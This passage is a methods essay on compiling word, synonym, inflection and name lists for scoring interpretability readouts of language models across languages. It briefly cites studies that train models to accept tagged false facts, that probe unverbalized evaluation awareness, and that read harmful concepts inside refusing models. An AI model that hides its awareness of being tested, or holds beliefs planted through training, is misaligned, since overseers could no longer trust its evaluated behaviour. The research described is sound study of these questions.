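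Translation failures made up more than half of all failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama-3.1. When the source words were Spanish, Aya-23 had a correct intermediate answer 85% of the time, and translation accounted for 72% of its failures. For Telugu, which its developers did not train it to support, the figures were 25% and 18%, because the model mostly failed to identify the word's meaning. When pairs that start from Telugu or end in English are excluded, translation was the main cause of failure in all remaining pairs for Aya-23 and 90% for Llama-3.1. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 produced the right word more often on the four pairs tested, but translation still caused a large share of its failures.

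English accounted for only 30.7% of the correct intermediate outputs in Aya-23 and 48.5% in Llama-3.1, so an English-only scorer would have missed more than half in both models. Most of the non-English outputs were in languages that also have a lot of text online. The scorer would have missed a smaller share of words, because a word that appears in Vietnamese at one layer may appear in English at the next. But it would still have classified some words as "not understood" when they were "understood but not translated", which is the distinction the study was designed to measure.

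The weakest part of the design is the uneven length of the word lists. The lists averaged 12.9 accepted words per concept in Russian, 9.8 in German and 7.5 in English, but only 2.3 in Marathi, 1.4 in Catalan and one in Chinese, Telugu and Amharic. The averages for all 36 languages add up to about 209, so an intermediate answer could match any of about 200 words, while a final answer in Marathi had to match one of two or three.

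A correct Marathi synonym from Llama-3.1 counted as a translation failure if it wasn't on the list. This may have inflated the highest figures, which were 91% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama-3.1 and 82% for Spanish to Catalan in Aya-23. Bafna and colleagues had people rate a sample of the lists, and the ratings were good, but the sample was in Polish and Turkish, whose lists have about ten words per concept. The gap between intermediate and final accuracy is so large that I expect the main result to hold with longer lists, but I am less sure of the comparison between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages.

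### The same word in Latin letters

When a model has to write in Hindi, its middle layers might show a Hindi word in romanized form (written in the Latin alphabet), rather than an English word or a word in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. *RomanLens* gives an example from Llama-2 in which the prompt asks for the Hindi translation of the French "porte" (door). Pieces of "darwaza" appeared from time to time between layers 20 and 29 before the model wrote the word in Devanagari.

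A romanized form passes the substitution test, since "darwaza" answers the question if the required script is ignored. It belongs with the spelling variants of the expected word, not with the translations, but should be reported separately. If "darwaza" appears, the model has already moved towards Hindi. A scorer that accepts only Devanagari and English will miss this, making the output language seem to emerge later than it does.

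The study covered five Indian languages, Chinese and Georgian. Software converted each expected word into Latin letters, and the scorer looked for tokens that matched all or part of the result. At the first step of generating the word, the scorer accepted the whole romanized word or any beginning of it. At the last step, it accepted the whole word or any ending, and at the steps in between, any run of letters from the word. For each of the last ten layers, the study reported the fraction of steps at which an accepted token had a probability above 0.1.

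Short pieces of a romanized word are risky evidence because many of them also mean something else. In the paper's example of "flower" in Malayalam, the readout showed "push", the beginning of "pushpam", and "poo", another Malayalam word for flower. Both are also English words. In Chinese, the usual romanization without tone marks merges many words, so "hua" can stand for "花" (flower), "画" (painting) or "话" (speech). I would therefore accept a short fragment only if the next piece of the same word follows it.

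Romanized forms are more common when the task is about spelling. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to transliterate about 130 Malayalam words, writing them in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek script without translating them. When a Llama-2 model transliterated "kaduva" ("tiger") into Devanagari, the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared in its upper layers before it wrote the word. Romanized pieces appeared for all five scripts, and more often than *RomanLens* had found for translation, repetition or cloze prompts.

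This is expected, because a transliteration task is only about how the word sounds. Transliteration also changes the answer set, since "tiger" is a correct intermediate answer when the model has to translate the word into Hindi, but not when it has to transliterate it.

Scripts can also be scored without a word list, by adding up the probability of every token in a given script. *Language Defaults Before Content* did this for a model translating from English. When the target was Russian, the total for Cyrillic tokens was between 0.05 and 0.10 up to layer 23, then jumped to 0.38 at layer 24 and reached 0.97 by layer 33. When the target was Chinese, the total for Chinese characters also began to rise at layer 24. When the target was Nynorsk, which uses the Latin alphabet, the Latin total had already risen from about 0.50 to 0.94 by layer 19.

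These totals are good for locating the switch to a new script. But the Latin total combines English words, romanized Russian and meaningless fragments, so a high value is not evidence of English. Researchers who want to tell these apart need lists of both the romanized and the English answers.

### Choosing the languages

I suggest starting with the answer's forms in the output language, the prompt language, English and the model's other main training languages. Without the output language, one can't see when the model switches to the language it was asked for. If that language doesn't use the Latin alphabet, the list should also include its romanized forms, with a separate total.

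The prompt may contain more than one language. Bafna and colleagues gave an English instruction and a Spanish word, so English and Spanish both count as prompt languages. Wendler and colleagues found no probability on the source language in their translation task, but this is worth rechecking in each new model. Any word that appears in the prompt should stay in its own set, as explained earlier.

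The list should include English even for a model that specializes in another language. English was the strongest latent language in most of the models above, and measuring it is the only way to show that it is weak in others, such as LLM-jp-3.

The other training languages are the hardest to choose, because developers often don't publish the proportion of each language in the training data, as with Baichuan2, one of the Chinese models that Zhong and colleagues tested. The developer's list of supported languages is a reasonable substitute, but it is incomplete. Llama-3.1 doesn't officially support Indonesian, yet Bafna and colleagues found that the model behaved much as it did with supported languages. It is therefore worth checking the top tokens on a few practice prompts and adding any language that keeps appearing. Languages related to the output language deserve particular attention, as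 the Japanese words in Chinese translation tasks show. The practice prompts should not be part of the final test.

The choice can change a result. Suppose the prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French "préparation", and two models give the following probabilities at one middle layer. The values are invented, but the pattern follows the example from Zhong and colleagues. Model A, trained mostly on English, gives 0.50 to English, 0.03 to Chinese, and 0.01 each to French and Japanese. Model B, trained on Japanese and English, gives 0.45 to Japanese, 0.12 to English, 0.04 to Chinese, and 0.01 to French. The French figures exclude the word in the prompt.

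| Language left out | Model A: total | Model A: leading language | Model B: total | Model B: leading language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | English | 0.62 | Japanese |
| Chinese | 0.52 | English | 0.58 | Japanese |
| French | 0.54 | English | 0.61 | Japanese |
| English | 0.05 | Chinese | 0.50 | Japanese |
| Japanese | 0.54 | English | 0.17 | English |

If we leave English out of the scoring, model A seems to have barely found the answer, and the little that is readable seems to be in Chinese. If we leave out Japanese, model B looks like a weaker version of model A that also works through English. Leaving out French or Chinese changes little at this layer, but without Chinese we would not see the later switch to the output language.

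The list of languages doesn't have to be very long. Bafna and colleagues expect that adding more unsupported languages would change only the rare cases. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* compared shorter and longer lists of candidate languages on open-ended text. Within each model, the results were fairly similar for how strongly one language dominated and how often it differed from the prompt's language. This is only indirect support, because the study measured the language of the readout, not whether the answer was correct. Every extra language also adds words that can match by chance, which is a good reason to leave out languages the model hardly knows.

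A language with ten accepted words per concept will match more often than a language with one, even if the model favours both equally. To compare languages, one can limit each to the same number of words, choosing the most common ones. The full lists are better for checking whether the model has found the answer at all.

Finally, the score for each language should be its share of the probability over the whole vocabulary, not its share of the total for the languages counted. In model B, English has a probability of 0.12 whether or not Japanese is counted, but its share of the languages' total is 19% with Japanese and 71% without.

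## Collecting synonyms and inflected forms

Leaving correct words off the list can make a model score 0% even when some of its answers are correct. This may partly explain why the smallest Llama-2 scored 0% on the Estonian cloze test, since Wendler and colleagues accepted only one Estonian word per sentence.

Other explanations are possible. GPT-4 wrote the original sentences in English and software translated them, so some gaps may have been hard for anyone to fill. Llama-2 was also trained on very little Estonian, and only one of the 99 test words had its own token. However, the same model had some success translating words into Estonian, a task that leaves less choice of words. Missing synonyms are therefore a plausible partial explanation, but only rescoring the test with a longer list would show how much they explain.

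Missing inflections are a less likely cause, because Wendler and colleagues counted every token that could begin the expected word, and most inflected Estonian words begin like the dictionary form. The exceptions are words whose stem changes, such as "käsi" (hand), which becomes "käe" in the genitive.

### Synonyms from a lexical database

Dumas and colleagues took their synonym sets from BabelNet, a large multilingual database organized by meaning. Their set for "shop", for example, includes "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* later reused these sets.

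BabelNet extends the English database WordNet to other languages. Hauer and Kondrak (2021) explain in *One Sense Per Translation* that the basic unit of such databases is the synset, a set of words that share one sense. "Bank" belongs to one synset for the side of a river and to another for the financial institution. In BabelNet, a synset also contains words from other languages, so the French "rive" and "berge" are in the riverbank synset. To build an answer set, a researcher finds the synset that matches the prompt and copies its words in each language needed.

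Two words can share a synset if they are interchangeable in at least one context. The prompt may not be such a context, so every word from the database still has to pass the substitution test.

Hauer and Kondrak also measured how senses and translations correspond in BabelNet 4.0. They used between 17,404 and 20,426 English words with at least two senses, with the number depending on the translation language.

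| Share of ambiguous English words for which | Italian | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| no sense has more than one translation | 16.3% | 22.8% | 10.3% |
| no translation covers more than one sense | 59.5% | 77.4% | 75.7% |
| every sense has a translation | 47.4% | 38.3% | 40.3% |

The first row strongly supports using synonym sets. For 77% to 90% of these words, at least one sense has several translations, so a list with one translation per sense would omit some of those translations.

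The second row gives the remaining 22.6% to 40.5% of the words, for which at least one translation covers two or more of the English word's senses. A match with such a translation may not show which sense is meant. In an extreme example, the French "ordre" translates all 15 senses of "order", so "ordre" in a readout could mean a command, a sequence or a religious order.

The third row shows that more than half of the words have a sense with no translation in the database. Sometimes the language has no exact equivalent, as with "performer" in French, and in other cases the entry may be missing. Either way, an empty set of translations can make the model appear to lack the concept in that language.

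These percentages don't measure whether BabelNet's entries are correct. The part of the study closest to an accuracy test used a different database, MultiWordNet, to identify the senses of English words from their Italian translations. Of the 19,179 ambiguous words it could label, the method got 15,545 (81%) right. Hauer and Kondrak also report 88%, but that figure includes words with only one sense, which the method can't get wrong.

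The databases also separate very similar senses. BabelNet has one synset for "overcome" meaning to win a victory and another for "overcome" meaning to deal with something successfully, so a good synonym may be in a neighbouring synset. About 56% of the synsets in WordNet 3.0 contain only one word and so provide no English synonym. It's therefore worth checking neighbouring synsets before concluding that a word has no synonyms.

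### Adding inflected forms

A lexical database normally lists dictionary forms, such as the singular of a noun or the infinitive of a verb. A readout can show any form, so the inflections have to come from elsewhere. One source is UniMorph, a public collection of inflection tables for many languages. Each entry gives a dictionary form, an inflected form and a code for the grammar, such as "noun, genitive, singular". The procedure has five steps:

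1. Write down the dictionary form and part of speech of every accepted synonym.
2. Look up all of its inflected forms, which together make up its paradigm.
3. Merge forms that are spelled alike, and add any common variants that the table lacks.
4. Apply the substitution test to each form, and keep those that pass.
5. Check whether any of the remaining spellings also belongs to a different word, and mark those as ambiguous.

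Russian is a good test because its nouns have six cases in both singular and plural. Suppose the prompt asks for the Russian translation of "fleur". The expected answer is "цветок", and its paradigm looks like this:

| Case | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Nominative | цветок | цветы |
| Genitive | цветка | цветов |
| Dative | цветку | цветам |
| Accusative | цветок | цветы |
| Instrumental | цветком | цветами |
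| Prepositional | цветке | цветах |

The nominative and accusative are identical here, so the 12 cells contain ten different spellings. Step 3 adds a second plural and its case forms: "цветки", which Russian speakers use mainly for individual blossoms. All of these forms pass the substitution test, because any word that gives the meaning of "fleur" answers the prompt, whatever its case or number.

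Step 5 shows that four plural forms of "цвет", Russian for "colour", are spelled exactly like plural forms of "цветок" ("flower"): "цветов", "цветам", "цветами" and "цветах". This hardly matters for a prompt about gardens, but for a prompt about painting flowers, a high score on "цветов" could come from the wrong word, so the score should be reported both with and without those four forms. Using only "цветок" avoids the ambiguity but misses other unambiguous forms, including the common plural "цветы".

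Changing a word's grammatical form sometimes changes whether it is a correct answer. A plural, for example, can have a meaning of its own. If a prompt asks what people drink water from, "glass" is correct, but "glasses" is more likely to mean spectacles. In other cases, the prompt requires a particular form. After the Russian word for "five", the word for "flower" must be in the genitive plural, "цветов". If a middle layer's readout shows "цветок" instead, it has the right concept in the wrong form, and should count as correct only if the study tests meaning rather than grammar.

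Case matters most in languages that use endings where English uses prepositions. In Estonian, "suhkruga" means "with sugar" and "suhkruta" means "without sugar". Both are forms of the same noun, but they are opposite answers to "How do you take your coffee?" If the prompt asks only for the Estonian word for sugar, both count as correct.

The same reasoning applies to tense. The Spanish "cerró" (it closed) and "cerrará" (it will close) are equally good evidence that a model has found the verb for "close". But only "cerró" is correct if the question is what the shop did yesterday. Schut and colleagues ignored tense when matching words to their English equivalents, which was reasonable because they wanted to know whether the English word appeared at all.

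An inflection table doesn't cover separate words derived from the original. The table for "confuse" includes "confused" but not "confusion", which is a noun with its own dictionary entry. Whether "confusion" counts as a correct answer depends on the prompt, so it should go through the substitution test as a new candidate.

### Translation software, language models and the model's own text

Translation software can do something that a database can't, which is to choose a sense from the context. Wendler and colleagues gave the translation service DeepL each word twice, once alone and once inside its cloze sentence. They dropped the cloze item when the two translations disagreed. This is a cheap way to catch errors, though in a language like Russian it may also discard correct translations that the sentence has put into another case. (Dumas and colleagues describe BabelNet as a replacement for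 GPT-4 translations, but Wendler and colleagues' appendix names DeepL as the translator.)

The drawback is that software often returns only one word, and when it returns more, the number varies by language. The lists that Bafna and colleagues collected, for example, averaged 12.9 accepted words per concept in Romanian but only 2.7 in Greek. Romanian doesn't have five times as many synonyms as Greek, so most of this difference must come from the tools.

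A third option is to use a language model to list all the words that would answer the prompt. It can take the context into account, return many synonyms and include informal words that a database leaves out. It can also return words that are merely related, or make up an inflected form in a language it handles poorly, so someone who knows the language should check the list. The list also shouldn't come from the model under study, because that model will leave out any synonym it hasn't learned, and the score won't reveal the gap. Using a different model, without showing it any readouts, avoids this.

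The fourth option is to collect the words from text that the studied model has written. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, did this for falsity, a concept with no single correct word. They trained models to treat any statement inside a special tag as true, then checked whether the models still represented false statements as false. At each token and layer, they counted how many of the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens expressed falsity.

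The researchers' list of falsity words had 15 English terms, such as "false", "wrong" and "bogus", and 35 Chinese terms. They included Chinese because the readouts of their main model, Qwen3-8B, contained both languages, and they took the Chinese terms from the model's own reasoning. A general-purpose database might not have supplied the same words, since the model expresses doubt with words ranging from "error" and "contradiction" to "forged" and "myth". The list worked well on the original model, where an average of 0.534 of the top ten tokens were falsity words just after a false statement, compared with 0.007 after a true one.

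The English list, compiled without a systematic procedure, includes "confuse", "confused", "confusing" and "confusion", as well as "misunderstand" and "misunderstanding", but omits "misunderstood". It also lacks "fake" and "myth", which the Chinese list covers. These gaps matter little for comparing true and false statements within one model, but they would bias a comparison between English and Chinese.

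Mining synonyms from the model's outputs can also be circular, because a readout often shows words that the model is about to write. If researchers mine synonyms and score readouts on the same prompts, matches are nearly guaranteed, so they should use different prompts for each.

If training leads a model to express doubt in new words, a score based on a list mined from its old vocabulary will fall even if the doubt is still there. After Sutradhar and Roger's training, the score for false statements inside the tag fell to 0.013, about the same as for true ones. The drop alone could mean either that the model no longer registered the statements as false or that the list had stopped working.

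Two of their checks help distinguish these. In the first, they put false statements in the system prompt without the tag. The trained models still scored between 0.31 and 0.34, well below the original model's 1.74 but enough to show that the list could still detect something. In the second, they told the models twice that a statement was wrong and recorded whether they gave it up. If the list measures doubt, a model should give up statements with higher scores more readily. A model with an extra stage of reinforcement learning did, with a rank correlation of −0.37 between the score and how often the model held on to the statement. In the model without that stage, the correlation was 0.03, so the list didn't predict which statements that model would abandon. I would trust the list for the large difference between true and false statements in the original model, but not for ranking individual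 statements.

For answers with a known meaning, the best starting point is a database plus inflection tables, with translation in context to choose the sense. Language models can help fill gaps. Mining is best suited to loose concepts such as doubt, where nobody can predict which words the model will use.

### Fixed lists or judged tokens

Researchers can judge each token that appears in the readout instead of listing accepted words in advance. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *DANGERLENS* to study which harmful concepts are readable inside models that refuse harmful requests. They took the top 20 tokens of a Jacobian lens at each layer and position, without filtering them by a word list, and had a language model rate each token's relevance to the prompt from 1 to 3.

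Judging words after seeing the readout risks favouring the result the researchers hope for, even unintentionally. The method avoids this by blinding the judge. The judge was given the prompt, the type of harm and one token, but not the model or layer the token came from, its rank, or what the researchers expected to find.

Yang and colleagues also had people rate 700 prompt-token pairs. They told the raters to judge the word itself and not to borrow meaning from the prompt, so a question about making drugs doesn't make "how" a harmful word. The same rule would help when judging answers, because a rater who already has "flower" in mind may see it in any fragment that begins with "fl".

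The human ratings supported the judge's positive decisions. The main rater confirmed 107 of the 110 explicit hazard terms to which the judge had given the top score. A second rater scored 100 of the pairs and agreed with the main rater on 94%, under a rule that tolerated some differences. These figures give little information about how many relevant words the judge rejected. Those rejections matter just as much for an answer set, because a rejected synonym has the same effect as one missing from a list.

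Judging is also less consistent than a fixed list, with which a word always gets the same label. Yang and colleagues repeated their training several times and had the tokens judged separately for each run, so the same word could count in one run but not in another. The two models compared within each run shared the same labels, which keeps each comparison fair.

Second, a judge scores only the tokens at the top of the readout. In the three model sizes that Yang and colleagues tested, the top 20 tokens held a median of 82%, 93% and 97% of the probability. That is enough to find the dominant concepts, but a correct word at rank 50 gets no score. A fixed list makes it possible to measure the probability of every accepted word at every layer, including early increases such as a rise from 0.001 to 0.1.

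The fixed list misses correct words that nobody thought to include, but a judge is good at finding them, so the two methods work well in sequence. A blinded judge can first search the readouts of some practice prompts for correct words missing from the list. The researchers then add those words, freeze the list and use it to score new prompts. Some of the judge's questions should pair a token with the wrong prompt, to measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers.

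### Using a list on another model

The best evidence on whether lists transfer comes from *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026), which compared five versions of Pythia-410M with the same design, vocabulary and training text. They differed only in their seed, which sets the random numbers that a model starts training from.

Tuomi applied the output matrix to the difference between two prompts' vectors, rather than to a single vector as in a plain logit lens. The two prompts differ in one respect, such as a sentence about a girl who grew up in Paris speaking French and the same sentence with Tokyo and Japanese. Subtracting the vectors cancels what the prompts have in common, so the top tokens should reflect how they differ. He did this for contrasts in nationality, time, temperature and sentiment.

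The top ten tokens differed almost entirely between models. The average overlap between two lists, measured as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both, was 0.08, which means that two lists typically shared only one or two tokens. For nationality, "Alger" appeared near the top in all five models, but was followed by "France" in some and by "Québec" or "Belgium" in others. For sentiment, the top tokens were mostly fragments and unrelated words.

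Word lists may still be reusable, because words chosen for their meaning worked in all five models even though the words at the top of the readout did not carry over. In the same experiment, Tuomi also chose words for each concept and for its opposite, and checked which group the difference favoured. It favoured the right group for every contrast in every model, 20 times out of 20.

A list built from a database or dictionary should therefore transfer much better than one mined from a single model's readouts. Results from larger models also suggest this. When Tuomi contrasted "hot dog" with "cold dog", the food words included "delicious" in Phi-2, "burgers" and "cuisine" in Pythia-1.4B, and "flavor" in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A list mined from Phi-2 alone could easily miss the other models' words, but a broad list of food words would include them all.

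The figure of 0.08 probably overstates the problem for questions with one correct answer. Pythia-410M is a small model with many illegible readouts, and a contrast such as "French rather than Japanese" can bring up many related words. A translation prompt has far fewer plausible answers. Wendler and colleagues found the same pattern of English followed by Chinese when they repeated their analysis on Mistral-7B, a model from another developer.

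*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the list that Gurnee and colleagues compiled from Claude Sonnet 4.5's readouts to a different model, along with a recreated version of their control list. It tests how well the total probability of each list separates cases where the model shows the behaviour of interest from cases where it doesn't. This is the right kind of test for a borrowed list because it compares the list with something outside the readout. The researchers also chose the layers without looking at the labels, so they could not pick the ones where the list happened to work best.

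The accepted words are worth keeping when moving to a new model, but they should be checked again on a few practice prompts, because the new model may produce synonyms that never appeared in the old one, or more words from another language. The tokens need more work, since a word that is a single token in one vocabulary may be split into three in the next.

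## Collecting names for people, places and things

The answer to a factual prompt is often a name, and dictionaries are little help with names. "Blossom" can replace "flower" because the two words mean nearly the same thing, but nothing in the meaning of "West Point" connects it to "United States Military Academy". Someone has to know that both names refer to the same college. The substitution test still works, but the judge must check whether a form refers to the same person, place or thing.

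*Debate to Align* (2026) describes a system for matching entries across databases, in which one component only compares names. That component's instructions list aliases, translations, abbreviations, nicknames and historical names. These often look nothing like the official name. For example, Mohamed Abdullahi Mohamed, a former president of Somalia, is better known as Farmaajo, and the game developer SCE Studio Liverpool used to be called Psygnosis. People also go by their surnames, and in languages such as Russian, names change their endings with grammatical case.

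### Alias lists and their errors

Researchers usually start with Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers maintain. It gives each entity an identifier and, in each language, a main label and a list of aliases. A researcher who finds the right identifier can collect names in many languages and scripts without translating anything.

Some question-answering datasets include lists of aliases for their answers. PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata facts, takes its aliases from Wikidata, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, takes them from Wikipedia. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) added aliases from knowledge bases to the accepted answers of three datasets, including TriviaQA. The share of model answers that exactly matched an accepted answer rose on all three, and people checked that the added aliases were valid. *'Tis but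 Thy Name* (2022) provides a much larger collection, with 11 million names for a million entities.

These lists contain three kinds of error. The first is missing names, which are most common for obscure entities and in languages with few Wikidata editors. Missing names make comparisons between entities unfair, just as word lists of uneven length make comparisons between languages unfair.

The second problem is names that are too broad. One TriviaQA question asks where in England Judi Dench was born. The answer is York, and the accepted names include its Old English name, "Eoforwic", but also "York ham", "Park Grove School" and "The weather in York", presumably because Wikipedia redirected those titles to its article on the city. Another question, whose answer is the novelist Sinclair Lewis, also accepts "Grace Hegger", his first wife's name.

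An alias can also be correct but too short to identify the answer in a readout. PopQA accepts "pol" for "politician", which does little harm when a person has written "pol" as a complete answer. In a readout, "pol" could be the start of "police", "policy" or "polar".

The third kind of error is an alias that several entities share. "Congo" can mean either of two neighbouring countries, and "Lennon" can mean John or his son Julian. A shared alias can stay on the list if nothing else with that name is a plausible answer to the prompt. Otherwise, it needs the same treatment as any other ambiguous word.

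### The first token of one name

Names are especially important in research on two-step questions, where the model has to work out an entity that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it should first identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother, Lula. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the unspoken middle entity with the logit lens. They read the vector at the last token of the description, here the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", and defined an entity recall score:

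$$\mathrm{EntRec}_\ell(e) = \log p_\ell\big(e^{(0)}\big).$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the logit lens's probability at layer $\ell$, and $e^{(0)}$ is the first token of the entity's name, which is the title of the entity's Wikidata page. If the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the score rises from −6.9 to −4.6.

"Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?" uses 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types to test whether an entity's score is higher when the prompt describes it correctly than when it describes something else. For example, the score for Stevie Wonder should fall when "Superstition" is replaced with "Thriller", a Michael Jackson song. At the best layer, the correct description scored higher in 71% of cases for the smallest Llama-2 model, 72% for the middle one and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

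This comparison scores the same token in two prompts, so a token that the logit lens favours everywhere gains no advantage. But it can't separate the right entity from the wrong one when their names begin with the same token. The dataset includes both the University of Mumbai and the University of Birmingham, and a high score for "University" doesn't show which one the model represents. "The Jungle Book" is a worse case because its first token is probably just "The", which begins many other names. Some of the differences between the 52 types of prompt may therefore come from how the names begin.

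The score also gives no credit for any other name, such as "Wonder", or "West Point" when the expected name is "United States Military Academy". The dataset lists "SCE Studio Liverpool" as the developer of *Armour-Geddon*, a 1991 game released under the name Psygnosis, so a model that had correctly identified the developer might well score low. Results from the Jacobian lens on two-step questions depend on the chosen name in the same way.

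Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using only the first token is an approximation, and they tested it. They cut the prompt off after the description and added a comma, so that the name would naturally come next. In most of the middle and late layers of the smallest model, nudging the vector to raise the score usually made the name's first token more likely after the comma. This shows that the score tracks the model's tendency to produce that token, but a model that would have produced "Farmaajo" still gets no credit.

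Some of the same researchers later used full alias sets. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) introduced SOCRATES, a dataset of 7,232 two-step questions. Each question has a set of names for the starting entity, another for the middle entity and another for the answer. They used the answer's names to grade the model's output. They also used aliases to remove questions that a model could answer from memory, dropping a question if any name of the starting entity appeared in the same document as any name of the answer.

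An alias list may be good enough for grading but not for filtering, or the reverse. A missing alias makes the model look worse in grading, because a correct answer counts as wrong, but a missing alias in filtering can make the model look better, because a question with a shortcut stays in the test.

### Reading whole names from generated text

Another approach avoids single tokens by having the model write the name out. *Patchscopes* (2024) introduced the method, which copies a vector from one prompt into another and reads the text the model generates. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) applied it to two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the middle entity is John Lennon. The prompt that receives the vector gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with a placeholder, "x". The researchers replaced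 the vector for "x" with the one under study, so the model should continue with the name and description of whatever that vector represents.

They inserted the vector from each layer into every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time. If any continuation was about John Lennon, they counted him as present at the layer the vector came from. By this rule, they found the middle entity at the end of its description in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the model went on to answer correctly. In early layers, the method could find an entity that was not among the top tokens of an ordinary readout.

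The rule is lenient, however, because in a model with 32 layers it allows about 96 continuations for each original layer, and one match is enough. The paper also doesn't specify which names count, so it's unclear whether "Lennon" alone would pass, or whether a description of an English singer would pass without naming him.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this setup to test whether models resolve a question one step at a time. The researchers ran the procedure three times per question on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B, using questions with two to four steps from the MQuAKE dataset. For each entity in the chain, they recorded how often it appeared in the generated text and the earliest layer at which it did. They refer to Biran and colleagues' setup but give no alias list or separate rule for matching names.

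If models worked step by step, the first middle entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer. On the four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable first on average, by layer 4.2 at the prompt's last token, compared with layer 5.6 for the first middle entity at the subject's last token. Among the four-step questions where both could be found, the final answer came strictly earlier in 70%, compared with 37% of two-step questions. In GPT-J, the middle entity came first on average on four-step questions, at layer 5.4, and the answer followed at layer 9.5.

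The earliest layer recorded for an entity is very sensitive to the names collected for it, because one chance match in a shallow layer can set it. Liu and colleagues note that text generated from shallow layers is noisy and may mention a frequent country or city by coincidence. As a check, they kept only the 10% of generated texts most similar to the question. The order in Llama 3 stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on whether they filtered within each question or across the whole dataset.

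The filter may also miss some coincidences, because a chance mention of a country can look relevant to a question about countries. Google PAIR, a research group that published an interactive guide to Patchscopes, found that the layer at which a model resolves an entity varies with the type of entity (TV show, person or country) and the number of tokens in its name. If the final answers in MQuAKE have more common or shorter names than the middle entities, that alone could produce some of the inversion. A fairer test would compare entities of the same type, with equally common names and equally long alias lists.

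### Ottawa in the middle layers, Toronto in the output

Accepting names in several languages can show where a factual error arises. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking Llama-2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens shows the English "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the final output is "多伦多" (Toronto) instead of "渥太华" (Ottawa). With a scorer that accepted only the Chinese name, we would probably conclude that the model didn't know the capital.

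The example comes from a study of KLAR, a dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages that covers 20 relations such as capitals, official languages and places of birth. The researchers tested the smallest Llama-2 on 12 of the languages. It answered 81.4% of the questions correctly in English and 53.9% in Chinese.

For each question, they tracked the rank of the correct answer in the prompt's language and in English. Both ranks improved sharply from about layer 12. After layer 28, the English name fell in rank while the name in the prompt's language kept rising. When the model answered wrongly, the correct answer still rose in the middle layers, but the wrong answer overtook it near the end.

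They then fitted a linear map that skips the last layers, and Chinese accuracy rose to 61.4%. The increase supports their view that the model sometimes computes the right answer but loses it while switching languages. Most of the gap with English remained, however.

They graded the model's outputs on the full name because a wrong answer can start with the same token as the right one. Asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, the multilingual model BLOOM answered "南美洲" (South America) instead of "南极洲" (Antarctica). Both names begin with the same token, so a first-token grader would have marked the answer correct.

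However, KLAR accepts only one name per fact in each language, which causes errors in the other direction. One of the paper's examples of a failed language switch is a Hungarian question about the capital of the Byzantine Empire. The middle layers favoured "Constantinople", but the model answered "Bizánc" (Byzantium), which the study counts as wrong. Byzantium is an older name for the same city, so the model may have switched to a former name rather than to a different place. Toronto and Ottawa are different cities, so that example is still an error, but it would be useful to know how many of the others would remain errors with a proper alias list.

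Wikidata's labels are a safer source for lists of foreign names than translation software. In one of the study's tests, Google Translate turned the Catalan questions into English and the model's answers back into Catalan. Accuracy was 45%, compared with 77% when the model answered in Catalan directly. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of translating names, and accepting only one name per fact probably lowered accuracy further.

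### From alias list to answer set: the United States

One question in the SOCRATES paper asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, so the answer is the United States. Wikidata's English aliases for the country include "U.S.A." and "'Murica". The table adds some names in other languages and two candidates a language model might generate, "American" and "Washington".

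| Form | Decision for this prompt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "United States of America", "United States", "USA", "U.S.A." | Keep | Each names the country |
| "US", "U.S." | Keep in capitals only | In lower case, "us" is a pronoun |
| "America" | Keep, but mark as ambiguous | It can also mean the continent |
| "the States" | Keep as a whole phrase only | "States" alone could belong to many names |
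| "'Merica", "'Murica" | Keep | Joking spellings, but they name the country |
| "États-Unis", "Estados Unidos", "США", "美国" | Keep among the translations | Each names the country |
| "América" (Spanish) | Drop | It usually means the continent |
| "American" | Move to the related words | It describes someone or something from the country |
| "Washington" | Drop | It names a city, a state or the government |

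"America" passes the substitution test here because the prompt asks for a country. It should come off the list when it could also mean the continent, as in a prompt about where Columbus landed. Chinese requires the same care because "美国" (the United States) and "美洲" (the Americas) start with the same character.

Text cleaning makes "US" ambiguous. Scorers often convert everything to lower case and remove punctuation so that "USA" and "U.S.A." match, but this also turns "US" and "U.S." into "us", one of the most common words in English. If the scorer can't preserve capitals, both forms have to be left out of the list of accepted names. Even in capitals, "US" could be the beginning of "USSR", which hosted the previous Summer Olympics.

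Journalists write "Washington" for the American government because the government sits there. This is metonymy, or calling something by the name of something connected with it. "Washington" would be acceptable in a prompt about who signed a treaty with Moscow, but not in one about which country hosted the 1984 Olympics. Accepting it as a name for the United States causes a worse error when the country is the unstated middle entity. If the prompt asks for the capital of the country that hosted the 1984 Games, "Washington" is the final answer, and counting it as a name for the country would credit the model with identifying the host when the evidence is only for the capital.

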